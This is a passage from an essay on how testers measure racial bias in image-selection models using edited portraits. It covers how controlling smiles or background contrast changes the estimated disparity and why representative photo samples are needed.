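|---|---|---|---|
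| Leaves them as they are | 66 | 51.2 | 14.8 |
| Makes everyone neutral | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Makes everyone smile | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| Makes 80 per cent of each group smile | 66 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Makes 30 per cent of each group smile | 56 | 51.2 | 4.8 |

To measure who is worse off, the tester should leave the smiles as they are, because dark-skinned people experience the full disadvantage of being selected 14.8 points less often. The tester should control the smiles when the aim is to find out what the system responds to, but the table then has four estimates, from 0 to 16 points, because the response to skin tone depends on whether the person is smiling. Reporting the neutral and smiling results separately is better than choosing one of the four and calling it the system's racial bias.

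Making everyone smile may not make the pictures equivalent either. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with the candidates' genders swapped. The actors copied the candidates' words and gestures, and many in the audience reacted worse to the male version of Hillary Clinton than they had to the original. Some wondered why he smiled so much. People judged the same smile differently on a man. If a model also responds differently to the same smile depending on gender, that difference is part of its response to gender, and a tester who adjusts each smile to suit the person's gender will remove it from the test.

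### Whether to equalise contrast

A tester who darkens a face must also change the wall behind it to keep the contrast between them the same. Suppose darkening the skin lowers the portrait's score by 3 points against the original wall, but by only 1 point when the wall is adjusted to keep the contrast. If the new wall has no effect of its own, about 2 of the 3 points come from contrast with the background, which an engineer needs to know to fix the model.

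The 3-point loss matters more for the person in the picture, because the wall behind him doesn't change with his skin. A test of who is worse off should use the backgrounds people really have. As Yee and colleagues argued about Twitter's cropper, attributing the disparity to contrast does not excuse it.

Some researchers try to combine the two questions by tracing each route from race to the outcome and removing the effects of the unfair ones. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that someone must first decide which routes are fair. If an app picks the most cheerful pictures for a family album, rewarding smiles is its purpose. If an employer uses the same model to choose whom to interview, smiling in a photograph is a poor reason to prefer anyone, and a gap between groups that comes from smiles is still objectionable. Equalising every feature that differs between groups would hide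 that gap. A second essay in Phenomenal World (2020) criticises the related practice of measuring discrimination as whatever is left after researchers set aside wider racial inequality.

Edited portraits alone can't show which people a vision system treats worse, because the tester chose the expressions and backgrounds. To find out, the tester needs a representative sample of the photographs people actually submit.
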